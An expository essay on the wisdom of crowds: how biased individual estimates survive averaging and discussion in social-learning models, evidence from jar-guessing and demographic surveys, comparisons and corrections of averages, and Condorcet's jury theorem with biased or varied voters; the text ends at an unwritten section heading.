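In the 2003 paper that introduced the idea of persuasion bias, Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel also assume that each member starts with a signal equal to the truth plus noise that averages to zero. They use this assumption to justify the first round of averaging. If signals are normally distributed and unbiased, a rational listener should average them, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance). Only the later rounds are a mistake, because members treat repeated information as new. If the signals are biased, the first round is a mistake too, because a rational listener who knew the biases would subtract them before averaging.

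The usual explanation of crowd wisdom, which appeals to the law of large numbers, also assumes that individual errors average to zero. Condorcet's jury theorem, its counterpart for yes-or-no questions, requires each voter to be right more often than wrong. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, call zero-mean errors a common assumption and keep it while fixing other weaknesses of DeGroot's model. In that model, if one member of a finite connected network never changes their opinion, everyone else eventually adopts it. If everyone mishears their neighbours' opinions as slightly too high, the error is added again in every round, so opinions rise without limit.

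The proposed remedy is for members to move less. A member keeps an earlier opinion if it is within a small distance ε of the neighbours' current average, and otherwise moves just far enough to be within ε of it. In very large networks where nobody has too many contacts and the number of people within a given number of steps doesn't grow too fast, nearly everyone then ends up close to the truth, even with some members who never move and with mishearing of up to 0.9ε. But this rule cannot remove a bias in the first opinions, because adding 10 to every first opinion adds 10 to every later one.

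People in a conversation can make the assumption themselves. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) describes "Credulous Bayesians", who update their beliefs by the laws of probability but treat every opinion they hear as unbiased and independent. In one example, the quantity being estimated varies from case to case around 0 with a variance of 0.25, and each private signal has an error variance of 1. A member who knows only their own signal should divide it by 5, because most of a large signal is probably error. Three members with signals of 0, 1 and 2 would therefore estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4 on their own. If their errors are independent, they should all estimate 3/7, or 0.43, after pooling their signals. This is more extreme than any of their separate estimates.

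Now suppose that half of each signal's error variance comes from a source that all members share, such as the same newspaper. If credulous members pool their signals as before, their expected squared error is 0.20 for one person, 0.19 for two and 0.30 for ten, and it approaches 0.50 as the group grows. Someone who ignored the evidence and always answered 0 would have an error of 0.25. The ten members believe their error is only 0.07. If they allowed for the shared source, they could reduce their actual error to about 0.17. Glaeser and Sunstein prove more generally that a larger group of credulous members can be less accurate.

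### What the group settles on when signals are biased

Putting s_i = θ + b_i + e_i into DeGroot's limit gives

final opinion = θ + Σ w_i b_i + Σ w_i e_i

If influence is spread thinly enough, the last term vanishes by the same variance argument as before, but the middle term, the weighted bias, does not. A growing society with independent signals therefore learns the truth if and only if both the largest influence weight and the weighted bias go to zero.

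The weighted bias differs from the collective bias b̄ when influence and bias are related. The average influence weight is 1/n, so the covariance between weight and bias across the members is

Cov(w, b) = (1/n) Σ w_i b_i − (1/n) b̄

and multiplying by n and rearranging gives

Σ w_i b_i = b̄ + n × Cov(w, b)

If members' influence is unrelated to their bias, the covariance is zero and discussion leads the group to the same wrong answer as averaging their initial opinions. If members who lean high have more influence, the final opinion is higher than the simple average, which helps a crowd whose average is too low and harms one whose average is correct or already too high.

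In the running example, the seven-and-three crowd settles around 96 if everyone has equal influence. If the three members who lean high hold half of the influence, the weighted bias is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and the group settles around 100. The covariance term is then +4, which cancels the collective bias of −4. In the centred five-and-five crowd, if the five members who lean low hold 70 per cent of the influence, the weighted bias is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4, and the group settles around 96 after talking.

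| Crowd | Influence of the low and high camps | Centre of the final opinion | Expected squared error, 10 members | Expected squared error, 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven low, three high | 70% and 30% (equal weights) | 96 | 56 | 16.4 |
| Seven low, three high | 50% and 50% | 100 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Five low, five high | 50% and 50% (equal weights) | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Five low, five high | 70% and 30% | 96 | 62.4 | 16.5 |

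Ordinary differences in popularity could produce these shifts. If ties are mutual and members pay equal attention to each of their contacts, the three high members hold half the influence when each has seven contacts for every three that a low member has. With 1,000 members, no individual in any row of the table holds more than one six-hundredth of the influence. All four crowds satisfy Golub and Jackson's condition on influence as they grow, but only two of them learn the truth.

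Learning the truth also requires more exact conditions than in the original theorem. DeMarzo and his co-authors had found that a fixed group uses its information best only if its trust weights satisfy an exact equation. Golub and Jackson showed that a large society can come arbitrarily close to the truth without satisfying it. With biased signals, an exact condition is needed again, and it is Σ w_i b_i = 0. In the seven-and-three crowd, the high camp must hold exactly half the influence, and every percentage point above or below that moves the final opinion by 0.2 points. The exception is a society in which the biased members' combined influence shrinks to zero as the society grows, because the unbiased majority then decides the outcome.

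### Trust that follows past accuracy

Steffen Eger's *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* drops the assumption of unbiased first opinions and lets trust grow with past accuracy, so that members might learn whom to ignore. A group discusses a long series of similar topics. On each one, members average their opinions repeatedly until they agree, and then they learn the truth. Everyone adds a fixed amount to their trust in each member who was within some tolerance of the truth, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

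Counting close answers is a sensible way to assign trust if members believe that everyone's errors average zero. They should then trust each other in inverse proportion to the variance of their errors, and the count roughly does this. In Eger's illustration, 60 members have an error variance of 1 and 40 have a variance of 2. The ideal weights give the 60 members 75 per cent of the trust, while the counting rule gives them 60 to 68 per cent, depending on how close an answer must be to count. If everybody really is unbiased, a society using the rule learns the truth as it grows.

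When some members are biased, the result depends on which opinions the group checks against the truth. If it checks the final opinions, it can't tell members apart, because by then everyone agrees. All members are right or wrong together and gain the same trust, so the weights even out at 1/n and the group settles on its simple average, with the collective bias unchanged.

If the group checks first opinions instead, each member's influence becomes proportional to p_i, the chance that their first opinion lands within the tolerance, so the weighted bias is Σ p_i b_i / Σ p_i. This is because trust ends up proportional to the number of close answers, though Eger describes the proof as not rigorous. Biased members keep some influence because noise sometimes brings their answers close to the truth, and the rule gives these lucky answers as much weight as skilled ones.

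This rule would never correct the seven-and-three crowd. If a close answer is one within 5 points of the truth, members who lean 10 low and members who lean 10 high both give one 17 per cent of the time. Trust therefore stays equal, and the group settles around 96 on every topic. Unbiased members with the same noise would give close answers 20 per cent of the time, so even if the group had some, they would gain little extra trust. The larger a member's bias is relative to their noise, the less trust they earn, whichever way they lean.

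The rule can even favour a biased member over an unbiased one. A member who leans 10 low but has noise of only 10 is close to the truth 24 per cent of the time, more often than an unbiased member with noise of 20. This ranking is correct for someone choosing a single adviser, because the biased member's expected squared error is 200 and the unbiased member's is 400, but it is wrong for a large crowd, where the noise hardly matters. Eger makes the same distinction between a pair of people and a large group.

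When the biases are large compared with the noise, trust does change the outcome. In one of Eger's examples, a fifth of the members are unbiased, two fifths lean 3 units low and two fifths lean 1 unit high, all with noise of 1 and a tolerance of 0.25. The simple average is 0.8 too low. After trust adjusts, the low-leaning members have about 1 per cent of the influence, the unbiased members 44 per cent and the high-leaning members 55 per cent, and the group settles about 0.51 too high. (The paper gives 0.0278 as the high-leaning members' chance of answering within the tolerance. The normal curve gives 0.121, which is also the value implied by the published shares of influence.) The group ends up too high because the low-leaning members, who now have almost no influence, had been offsetting the errors of the high-leaning members.

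In Eger's model, a society with biased members can still find the truth, but only if trust stops changing as soon as everyone is right. In his illustration, one expert always knows the answer, which is 0, and 49 others guess at random between 0 and 1. At first everyone trusts only themselves, and members gain trust when their final opinion is within 0.2 of the truth. If none of the 49 guesses that closely on the first topic, only the expert gains trust. Everyone then agrees with the expert on the second topic, and trust stops changing with the expert in charge. The chance of this is 0.8 to the power of 49, or about 1 in 56,000. Otherwise the lucky guessers, about ten of them on average, permanently share influence equally with the expert, and the group's expected error is about 0.45.

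Checking first opinions gives the group more chances to identify the expert, because it needs just one topic on which only the expert is right. With a tolerance of 0.05, this happens on about 8 per cent of topics. If the reward for a correct answer is large enough to far outweigh members' earlier trust, that one topic shifts nearly all trust to the expert. In Eger's simulation it was the fifth topic. Eger calls these conditions challenging and points out that, under his own assumptions, a rational member would not freeze trust. If trust kept changing, the other 49 members would slowly regain influence through lucky guesses.

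Without freezing, the error depends on how many members are biased and by how much. If biased members who share a mean greatly outnumber the unbiased ones, their combined influence approaches 100 per cent and the group's final opinion approaches their mean. A long record of checked answers doesn't prevent this, because members use it only to decide whom to trust, not to adjust what anyone says.

### Influence weights in two papers from 2025

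More recently, *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) returned to the assumption that first opinions are unbiased. Members choose how much weight to put on their own current opinion, and the rest goes to their neighbours in fixed proportions. A more self-confident member has more influence on the final opinion, and each member picks the confidence that minimises the variance of their own final estimate. Como and colleagues prove that if members take turns adjusting their confidence, they reach an equilibrium in which everyone has the best estimate that full cooperation could have given them, even though each member considers only their own estimate and each choice affects everyone's result. At that equilibrium, each member's influence is inversely proportional to the variance of their first opinion.

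This is the best possible outcome only because Como and colleagues assume that first opinions are unbiased, which makes variance equal to expected squared error. Suppose that the seven low-leaning members of the running example have noise of 10 instead of 20. At the equilibrium they hold 90 per cent of the influence, up from 70, and the group settles around 91.9 instead of 96. The variance of the final opinion in a group of ten falls from 19 to 12.9, but its expected squared error rises from 35 to 78. If the three high-leaning members have the lower noise instead, the group settles around 102.6, which is closer to the truth than 96. Members who minimise variance can therefore reduce or increase the bias, and they cannot tell which from the variance alone.

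Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, also assume that every first opinion has a mean equal to the truth. They add hostile ties with negative trust weights, so that a member moves away from the opinions of people they dislike. In some networks the group still reaches agreement. The influence weights then sum to one, although some can be negative, so the final opinion is still centred on the truth, a property they call accuracy in the mean.

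When private signals are biased, negative influence can make the group's final opinion more biased than any member's signal. In one three-person network, the influence weights are −0.12, 0.78 and 0.34. If the first person's signal is 10 too low and the other two are 10 too high, the group's final opinion is about 12.3 too high. If the weights are all positive and sum to 1, the group's bias can't exceed the largest individual bias.

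In other networks, hostility splits the group into two camps that settle on opposite values, such as 2 and −2. The group's average is then generally biased, even though every first opinion was unbiased. In another three-person example, the truth is 5. One member ends at about −1.96 on average and the other two at about 1.96, so the group's average settles near 0.65. The variance of that average falls from 1.44 to 0.10, so repeated runs would give very similar wrong answers.

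This result depends on where the scale puts its zero, because the two camps mirror each other around that point. Such mirroring makes sense on a scale from strong opposition to strong support, but less sense for the weight of an ox, since nobody would guess a negative weight. Where the model does fit, it shows that private signals centred on the truth don't guarantee that the group stays centred on it once people start to react against each other. Eger found the same in a version of his model with two opposed groups, where some members can end up arbitrarily far from the truth although everyone's first opinion was almost exactly right.

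## Are guesses of quantities centred on the truth, and which average comes closest?

Most of the models in the last section assume that people's first opinions are centred on the truth. We can test that assumption by comparing real guesses with answers that can be counted or looked up. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, tested it with jars of small objects. They asked 812 people in Princeton and Santa Fe to guess the number of objects in one jar, with no time limit and a cash prize for the closest guess.

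The five jars held 54, 139, 659, 5,897 and 27,852 objects. For each one the guesses were close to lognormal, and their logarithms had a centre m and a spread (standard deviation) k. Both rose steadily with the true number of objects, J. In natural logarithms, the best-fitting lines were

m = 0.87 ln J + 0.68

k = 0.16 ln J − 0.30

The spread is about 0.34 for the smallest jar, which held 54 objects, and 1.34 for the largest, which held 27,852. So about two-thirds of the guesses are within a factor of 1.4 of the typical guess for the smallest jar, but only within a factor of 3.8 for the largest. The lines are based on five jars, and 602 of the 812 people saw the one with 659 objects.

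### From the lines to the averages

The median of a lognormal distribution is exp(m), because half of the logarithms lie below m and taking exponentials keeps the guesses in the same order, so half of the guesses lie below exp(m).

The mean is larger. If x is the logarithm of a guess, the guess itself is eˣ, and the mean is the average of eˣ over the normal curve. Multiplying the curve by eˣ changes its exponent to

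x − (x − m)²/(2k²) = m + k²/2 − (x − m − k²)²/(2k²)

The last term belongs to another normal curve with the same spread, centred on m + k² instead of m. The area under that curve is one, which leaves

mean = exp(m + k²/2)

For the jar of 659 objects, ln J is 6.491, so m is 6.327 and k is 0.739. The median guess should then be near 559, 15 per cent too low, and the mean near 735, 12 per cent too high. This crowd would have a collective bias of +76 even though 59 per cent of its members would guess too low. The actual guesses followed the same pattern, with the mean too high for four of the five jars and the median too low for four.

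### Why most people guess low and the mean is still too high

The slope of 0.87 explains the low guesses. Without logarithms, the first line becomes a typical guess of about 1.97 × J^0.87. Doubling the number of objects therefore multiplies the typical guess by only 1.83, and ten times as many objects multiply it by 7.4. Above about 187 objects, the typical guess is too low, and the shortfall grows with the number of objects. Psychologists have found this compression in many kinds of perception and describe it with Stevens' power law, which relates the size of a stimulus to how large it seems.

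A jar also hides most of its contents behind the outer layer. In the five experiments of *Underestimation of the number of hidden objects*, people guessed too few hidden objects even though they accurately judged the number of visible objects and the proportion of the scene that was covered, which was all the information they needed. In *The role of auditory and haptic cues in object enumeration within containers*, people judged the number of objects in closed boxes by sound and touch, and they too underestimated larger numbers.

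The high mean has a different cause, the long tail of large guesses. Someone who is equally likely to halve the true number or to double it has no bias on a logarithmic scale, but the average of those two guesses is 1.25 times the truth. Scatter that is even on a logarithmic scale therefore biases the mean upward, and more scatter biases it more. In the jar of 659, the typical guess is 0.85 times the truth and the tail multiplies this by exp(k²/2), or 1.31, so the mean is 1.12 times the truth.

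The mean guess is centred on the truth only if the tail of high guesses exactly offsets the compression. Nothing in how people look at jars makes the two effects equal, so when the mean is right for a particular jar, it is because of the jar's size and how much its viewers happen to disagree.

Part of the bias differs from person to person. According to the review *Phenomenology, Quantity, and Numerosity*, the psychologist De Marchi noted in a 1924 thesis that people's tendencies to underestimate or overestimate numbers persist over time. The individual bias b_i describes this tendency, and the low medians suggest that underestimators are usually in the majority.

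### The pull towards an expected value

Besides compression, such errors can arise because people who are unsure of a quantity move their answer towards the value they would expect for things of that kind. Estimates of population shares are the best-studied case. When YouGov, a polling company, asked Americans in 2022 what percentage of adults belonged to various groups, the average answer was 21 per cent for transgender people, against a true figure of 0.6 per cent, and 30 per cent for gay and lesbian people, against 3 per cent.

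Journalists and political scientists have often blamed prejudice or media coverage for errors like these. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, propose a more general cause. They assume that people think about a share p in terms of its odds, p/(1 − p), on a logarithmic scale, and that they mix what they know with what they expect:

log odds of the answer = γ × (log odds of the true share) + (1 − γ) × (log odds of the expected share)

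Here γ is the weight a person puts on their own evidence. If γ is one half and the expected share is 50 per cent, the person estimates a group that makes up 4 per cent of the population at 17 per cent, and one that makes up 80 per cent at 67 per cent. Even a respondent with perfect information would therefore overestimate the size of small groups and underestimate the size of large ones.

Landy and colleagues tested the model on two existing surveys. In the first, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated such things as the share of their fellow citizens who were Muslim, Christian, immigrant or over 65. The national averages were too high for small groups and too low for large ones in 95 of 98 cases. Their typical error was 17 percentage points, which fell to 6 after using the model to correct for the pull. In the second survey, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the foreign-born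 share of the population, and the correction reduced the error from 9 points to 5. The model was fitted to the same answers it was then used to explain, but it had only two adjustable numbers for 98 averages, so this probably did little to exaggerate its accuracy. In the first survey, the average estimate of immigration was too high in every country, in some cases eightfold. But most of these estimates were lower than the model predicts for a group of that size, whereas fear of immigrants should make them higher.

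A larger test by an overlapping team supports the general explanation. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, applied the same idea to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. The idea explained much of the error and did far better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups. People made the same mistakes about unpolitical groups, such as Americans who own a washing machine.

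Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that the pull cannot fully explain the overestimates. In earlier experiments, they and their colleagues showed people sets of faces of which 45 per cent were Black, and the average estimate was above 50 per cent. A pull towards an expected share below 50 per cent cannot raise an estimate above 50. When a quarter of the faces belonged to a minority, people also overestimated a Black minority by more than a white one. Kardosh and Sklar conclude that rare faces attract attention and stay in memory, so the evidence is biased before people make an estimate. They accept that both mechanisms operate. The objection is convincing for faces that people have just seen, but less so for a survey question about a whole country, because few respondents have seen anything like a fair sample.

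Where people get their evidence seems to matter. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, surveyed 866 Americans about the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country. They counted an answer as an overestimate if it exceeded the census figure by more than a tenth. Over 40 per cent of respondents overestimated the share in their neighbourhood or city, and over half overestimated it for their state and the country. White respondents who had people of colour among their friends, family or colleagues more often overestimated the share in their neighbourhood, whereas how much news they saw about people of colour mattered more for their national estimates. These are correlations, so they don't establish that contact or news caused the errors.

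When everyone in a crowd leans the same way on a question, averaging their guesses does not remove the shared error. Suppose the truth is 100, everyone has unbiased evidence with noise of 20, and everyone expects a value of about 80. A person who reports the midpoint between evidence and expectation gives answers centred on 90 with noise of 10. This lowers their expected squared error from 400 to 200, so it is sensible for anyone working alone. But the average of 1,000 such people has an expected squared error of 100.1, compared with 0.4 if they had all reported their raw evidence. Each person has accepted a bias to reduce noise that averaging would have removed anyway.

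The jar data fit this account as well as they fit compression. Since 0.68 is 0.13 × ln 187, the first of the two lines is the same as

m = 0.87 ln J + 0.13 ln 187

This has the form of Landy and colleagues' equation, with a weight of 0.87 on the truth and an expected value of 187 objects. Kao and colleagues attribute the bias to perception, but data from their five jars cannot show whether perception or expectation causes it. An experiment could test this by changing what people expect, for example by first showing them a series of much fuller jars.

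*Sequential sampling, magnitude estimation, and the wisdom of crowds* (Nash, 2017) controlled expectations by having 32 students estimate the areas of 210 circles on a screen and showing them the right answer after each one. For 31 of the 32, the circle size they neither overestimated nor underestimated was statistically indistinguishable from the average size in the series. Students with larger errors also adjusted their estimates less when a circle was unusually big or small.

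In Nash's experiment, the mean guess tended to be too low when the guesses had a long low tail and too high when they had a long high tail, as his theory predicts. The jar guesses seem to fit this pattern, with a long high tail and a mean that is too high. But the theory also implies that unusually large quantities should produce a low tail, and the fullest jars had the longest high tails. The theory may suit quantities on a familiar scale, such as cattle weights, better than numbers with no obvious upper limit.

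Nash also used the theory to reproduce the lopsided shape of Galton's 787 ox guesses, and the best match had five experts for every novice. That would support Perry-Coste's suspicion that most of the Plymouth entrants were cattle men. However, Nash could adjust five values to match four features of the distribution, so the good match is weak evidence about who was in the crowd.

Language models show a similar pattern. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 of their models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about two million. This trend explained only about 17 per cent of the models' bias across questions, so most of their shared error was unrelated to the quantity's size.

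### Choosing among the standard averages

Galton also preferred the median because he thought the mean would "give a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Adding one guess of a million to the 602 guesses for the jar of 659 objects would raise the mean by about 1,660, more than twice the number of objects in the jar, but would move the median by only half a place in the ranking.

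The same property protects the median against people who exaggerate on purpose. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) uses theory to compare ways of combining judgments, looking at whether the combined judgments stay consistent with each other and whether strategic voters can manipulate them. It finds that the median performs better overall than averaging, though the median still has some problems.

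These arguments don't show that the median is near the truth, and a shared error also remains in two other common remedies, the geometric mean and the trimmed mean. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm, and the trimmed mean discards the lowest and highest tenths of the guesses and averages the rest. Laan and colleagues recommend the geometric mean for lognormal guesses and trimming for guesses with many extreme values, because both give a steadier estimate of where the guesses are centred.

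The fitted lines give the value that each average would approach in a very large crowd.

| True number | Median and geometric mean | Trimmed mean | Midpoint of mean and median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 63 | 65 | 65 | 67 |
| 139 | 144 | 152 | 154 | 163 |
| 659 | 559 | 629 | 647 | 735 |
| 5,897 | 3,770 | 4,830 | 5,290 | 6,810 |
| 27,852 | 14,500 | 21,000 | 25,000 | 35,500 |

(The lines make the median slightly too high for the two smallest jars, although the actual median was too low for four of the five.) The median comes closest for the two smallest jars, and the midpoint of the mean and the median comes closest for the other three. The midpoint does well there because one of the two averages is too low and the other is too high. It would not help if both were too low. Kao and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between the mean and the median.

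The median was clearly closer to the truth than the mean for Lorenz and colleagues' question about immigration to Zurich, but the mean was closer for the weight of the Plymouth ox. Which is better depends on how people err about the particular kind of quantity, so no general rule about extreme guesses can settle it.

### Averages corrected for the known lean

If the lean is predictable, an analyst can subtract it. Kao and colleagues did this by running their fitted lines backwards. The median of the guesses should be exp(0.87 ln J + 0.68), and solving for J gives the corrected median:

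J = exp((ln(median) − 0.68) / 0.87)

The corrected mean takes one more step, because the mean depends on k as well as m. Putting both lines into exp(m + k²/2) and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation in ln J:

0.0128 (ln J)² + 0.822 ln J + 0.725 = ln(mean)

The positive solution is the estimate. The two corrections go in opposite directions, raising a median of 1,000 to about 1,285 and lowering a mean of 1,000 to about 899.

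The third method, maximum likelihood, uses all the guesses. The two lines specify a complete lognormal curve for each possible value of J, and the analyst chooses the J whose curve makes the actual guesses most probable. The estimate depends on the scatter of the guesses as well as their centre, because people disagree more about fuller jars. Suppose the logarithms of the guesses average to the logarithm of 1,000. If their standard deviation is 0.85, as the lines predict, the estimate is about 1,285. If it is 1, the estimate is about 1,370.

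Kao and colleagues compared three new methods (the corrected mean, the corrected median and maximum likelihood) with the mean, the median, the geometric mean, the trimmed mean and the midpoint of mean and median. They simulated crowds of many sizes looking at jars of many sizes, and counted how often one method came closer to the truth than another. Each new method beat each old one in 58 to 78 per cent of simulations. Maximum likelihood beat the corrected mean in 55 per cent and the corrected median in 63 per cent.

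All three methods remove the bias, so their ranking depends on how much random error they leave. With 100 people and the jar of 659, the standard error is about 8 per cent for maximum likelihood, 9 per cent for the corrected mean and 11 per cent for the corrected median. The median is already a noisy summary, and dividing its logarithm by 0.87 increases the noise by another 15 per cent. All three still do better than the uncorrected median and mean, whose typical errors, including bias, are about 17 and 15 per cent.

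The simulated guesses came from the same fitted lines that the corrections invert, so the corrections were bound to be right on average. When Kao and colleagues drew guesses from the real data instead, the corrections had a smaller advantage. The corrected median and the maximum-likelihood estimate still beat all five standard averages, but the corrected mean beat only three of them.

The corrections also need guesses about jars whose contents are already known. In the simulations, maximum likelihood beat the median with 20 such guesses and all five standard averages with 80. The corrected mean needed 105 guesses to beat all five, and the corrected median needed 175. With guesses drawn from the real data, all three methods needed about 200. That is far fewer than the 812 Kao and colleagues collected, but many organisers have fewer people than that to answer the question itself.

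The geometric mean can also do badly when a small crowd guesses a large number. With four guessers and a jar of about 22,000 objects, the best method depended on how close an answer had to be. The geometric mean was the least likely of all eight methods to land within 40 per cent of the truth, but the most likely to land within margins above 75 per cent. At that size, the lines put the centre of the geometric mean 46 per cent too low, so it usually falls outside a 40 per cent margin. But a low answer can never miss by more than 100 per cent, whereas a high one can miss by several hundred, and four people's guesses are scattered enough for that to happen often.

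The fitted numbers apply only to the task that produced them. If the formula for jars were applied to guesses of the Plymouth ox's weight, it would change Galton's median from 1,208 pounds to 1,596, and the mean from 1,197, which was exactly right, to 1,076. Kao and colleagues present the procedure as general, but they expect analysts to measure the bias again for each kind of quantity, within the range they intend to use. Whether errors on past forecasts are stable enough for this is a separate question. In the simulations, letting people hear each other's guesses made the maximum likelihood estimate much less accurate but hardly affected the corrected mean.

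### A thousand questions

In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tested crowds on a wider range of questions than guessing the contents of jars. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people recruited online to 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 subject areas. In 20 of the areas people gave a number, such as the population of a country, the calories in a dish or the price of a product. In the other 30 they chose from a list, for example of dog breeds. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the rest, so the study does not compare the median with the mean.

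On average, the median answer to a numerical question was closer to the truth than 66 per cent of individual answers, and its error was 22 per cent of the true value. On multiple-choice questions, the most popular choice was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The crowd ranked at the 60th percentile on these questions, though many ties between right answers pull that figure towards the middle.

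A rank of 66 is modest for a crowd of this size. More than 100 people answered each question, so if their answers had been centred on the truth, the median would usually have been very close to it and would have beaten nearly everybody. To estimate the bias, suppose the answers to a question follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ whose centre is off by b. The share of people who come closer than the crowd is then Φ(2b/σ) − 0.5, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rank of 66 makes this share 34 per cent, so b must be about half of σ. By the formula V/b̄², even an infinite crowd with that bias is only as accurate as the average of four unbiased people. The 1,000 questions varied far too much for one bell curve to fit them all, so this is only a rough guide to how far off centre ordinary crowds are.

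Many replications of the wisdom of crowds test only this kind of ranking. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025), which compares guesses by language models with guesses by people, replicated the effect with a new human crowd and defines it as a median closer to the truth than most individual guesses. The median guess of 559 for the jar of 659 objects would meet this definition, since the fitted lines imply that it is closer to the truth than 84 per cent of the guesses, but it is still 100 objects too low.

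Simoiu and colleagues also ranked the crowd over all 20 questions in a subject area. It did much better than on single questions, beating 86 per cent of people in the numerical areas and 87 per cent in the others. Few people can stay ahead of the median for 20 questions, because someone who is lucky or well informed on one question is often wrong on the next. The improvement was largest where nobody had much lasting expertise. The crowd's rank rose by 32 percentage points for retail prices but by only 13 for the populations of countries, because some participants knew that subject and kept beating the crowd.

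The size and direction of the bias vary with the question, so applying the same adjustment to every question can make estimates less accurate. In spring 2025 YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the sizes of five groups, and first told half of them that 3 per cent of adults is about 7.8 million people and 20 per cent is about 52 million. That half generally gave lower estimates than the other. Their estimates were more accurate for transgender people and gun owners, whose numbers the public overestimates, but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, whose numbers it underestimates. Their average error across all five groups was higher.

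## What happens when the crowd answers yes or no, or gives a probability?

Juries, committees and gamblers often have to choose between two answers. With no numbers to average, the group takes a vote. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when the majority is likely to be right. Suppose each voter is right with probability p and the votes are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

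If p is below one half, the theorem runs backwards.

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The reason is easiest to see by adding two voters to a group of 2m + 1. They can change the verdict only if the group was split by a single vote. They rescue a wrong verdict if exactly m members were right and both newcomers are right. They spoil a right one if exactly m + 1 members were right and both newcomers are wrong. Write q for 1 − p and K for the number of ways to choose m members out of 2m + 1. The majority's chance of being right then changes by

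K p^(m+2) q^(m+1) − K p^(m+1) q^(m+2) = K (pq)^(m+1) (p − q)

Everything on the right is positive except possibly p − q. Each extra pair therefore helps if p is above one half and hurts if it is below, however large the group already is. Laan and colleagues warn that a majority vote can be much worse than the opinion of one randomly chosen member, and the last column of the table shows how this happens.

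### What a biased crowd does with a yes-or-no question

Condorcet's condition plays the same role for votes as a centred crowd does for averages, but it is easier to meet. A majority only has to choose the right answer, whereas an average is correct only if the collective bias is exactly zero.

Suppose an organiser asks the seven-and-three crowd whether the quantity is more than 90. The truth is 100, so the right answer is yes. Because 60 per cent of the members have private signals above 90, a large crowd gets this right despite its bias. If the question is whether the quantity is more than 98, the right answer is still yes, but only 34 per cent of the low-leaning members and 73 per cent of the high-leaning ones have signals above the cutoff. That is 46 per cent of the whole crowd, and a majority vote among 101 members is right only about one time in five.

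When a crowd votes on whether a quantity is above or below a cutoff, the majority's answer shows which side of the cutoff the crowd's median is on. This crowd's median is about 95.7, so bias makes the majority wrong only when the cutoff is between 95.7 and the true value of 100.

### When voters or questions differ

The two camps in the last example had different chances of being right. In a large group of independent voters, the share of correct votes is close to the average of the voters' chances, so that average determines the result. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* therefore requires only that this average be above one half.

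The typical voter's accuracy can be a poor guide to this average. In a group of 1,000, suppose 300 members are right 90 per cent of the time and the other 700 only 40 per cent. The average is 55 per cent, and the majority is almost certainly right, although most members do worse than a coin toss. Now suppose 700 members are right 55 per cent of the time and 300 are right 30 per cent. The average is 47.5 per cent, and the majority is right about one time in twenty, although most members do better than a coin toss.

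In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the members' average accuracy is above 50 per cent. Three independent jurors who are right 95, 30 and 30 per cent of the time have an average accuracy of 52 per cent, but their majority is right only 49 per cent of the time. If they followed the first juror, they would be right 95 per cent of the time.

Competence also varies from question to question, which is a more serious problem for the theorem. Suppose 60 per cent of questions are easy, so that each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent are misleading, so that each voter is right 45 per cent of the time. Over all questions, a voter is right 66 per cent of the time, well above Condorcet's threshold of 50 per cent. The majority of 11 voters is right on 74 per cent of questions, but the majority of 101 is right on only 66 per cent, and the majority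 of 1,001 on 60 per cent. The largest group does worse than one voter because it gets almost every easy question right and almost every misleading one wrong.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, and this example shows its source. The voters are competent across all questions, but their votes are not independent, because learning that one voter was wrong makes it likelier that the question is misleading and that the others were wrong too. The votes are independent if we consider only a single question, but then nobody can guarantee that each voter is right more than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard the conclusion that huge groups are infallible as an artefact of unjustified premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists rival theorems in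 which very large groups remain fallible or a limited size is best, as in this example, where the best size is about ten voters.

The thousand-question test by Simoiu and colleagues is consistent with this. On more than a quarter of the multiple-choice questions, one wrong answer got more votes than the right one, and a larger crowd would probably have chosen the same wrong answer.

People can also make errors simply because one answer is rare. Those who seldom see a target tend to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested crowds that classified white blood cells. When one kind made up 10 or 90 per cent of the cases, pooling the answers could magnify individual errors instead of reducing them.

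High overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose one cell in ten is abnormal, and each labeller recognises 95 per cent of the normal cells but only 40 per cent of the abnormal ones. Each labeller is then right 89.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 101 labellers is right about 90 per cent of the time, but it finds only 2 per cent of the abnormal cells. An organiser therefore has to check whether p is above one half separately for cases where the answer is yes and cases where it is no.

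### Betting on favourites

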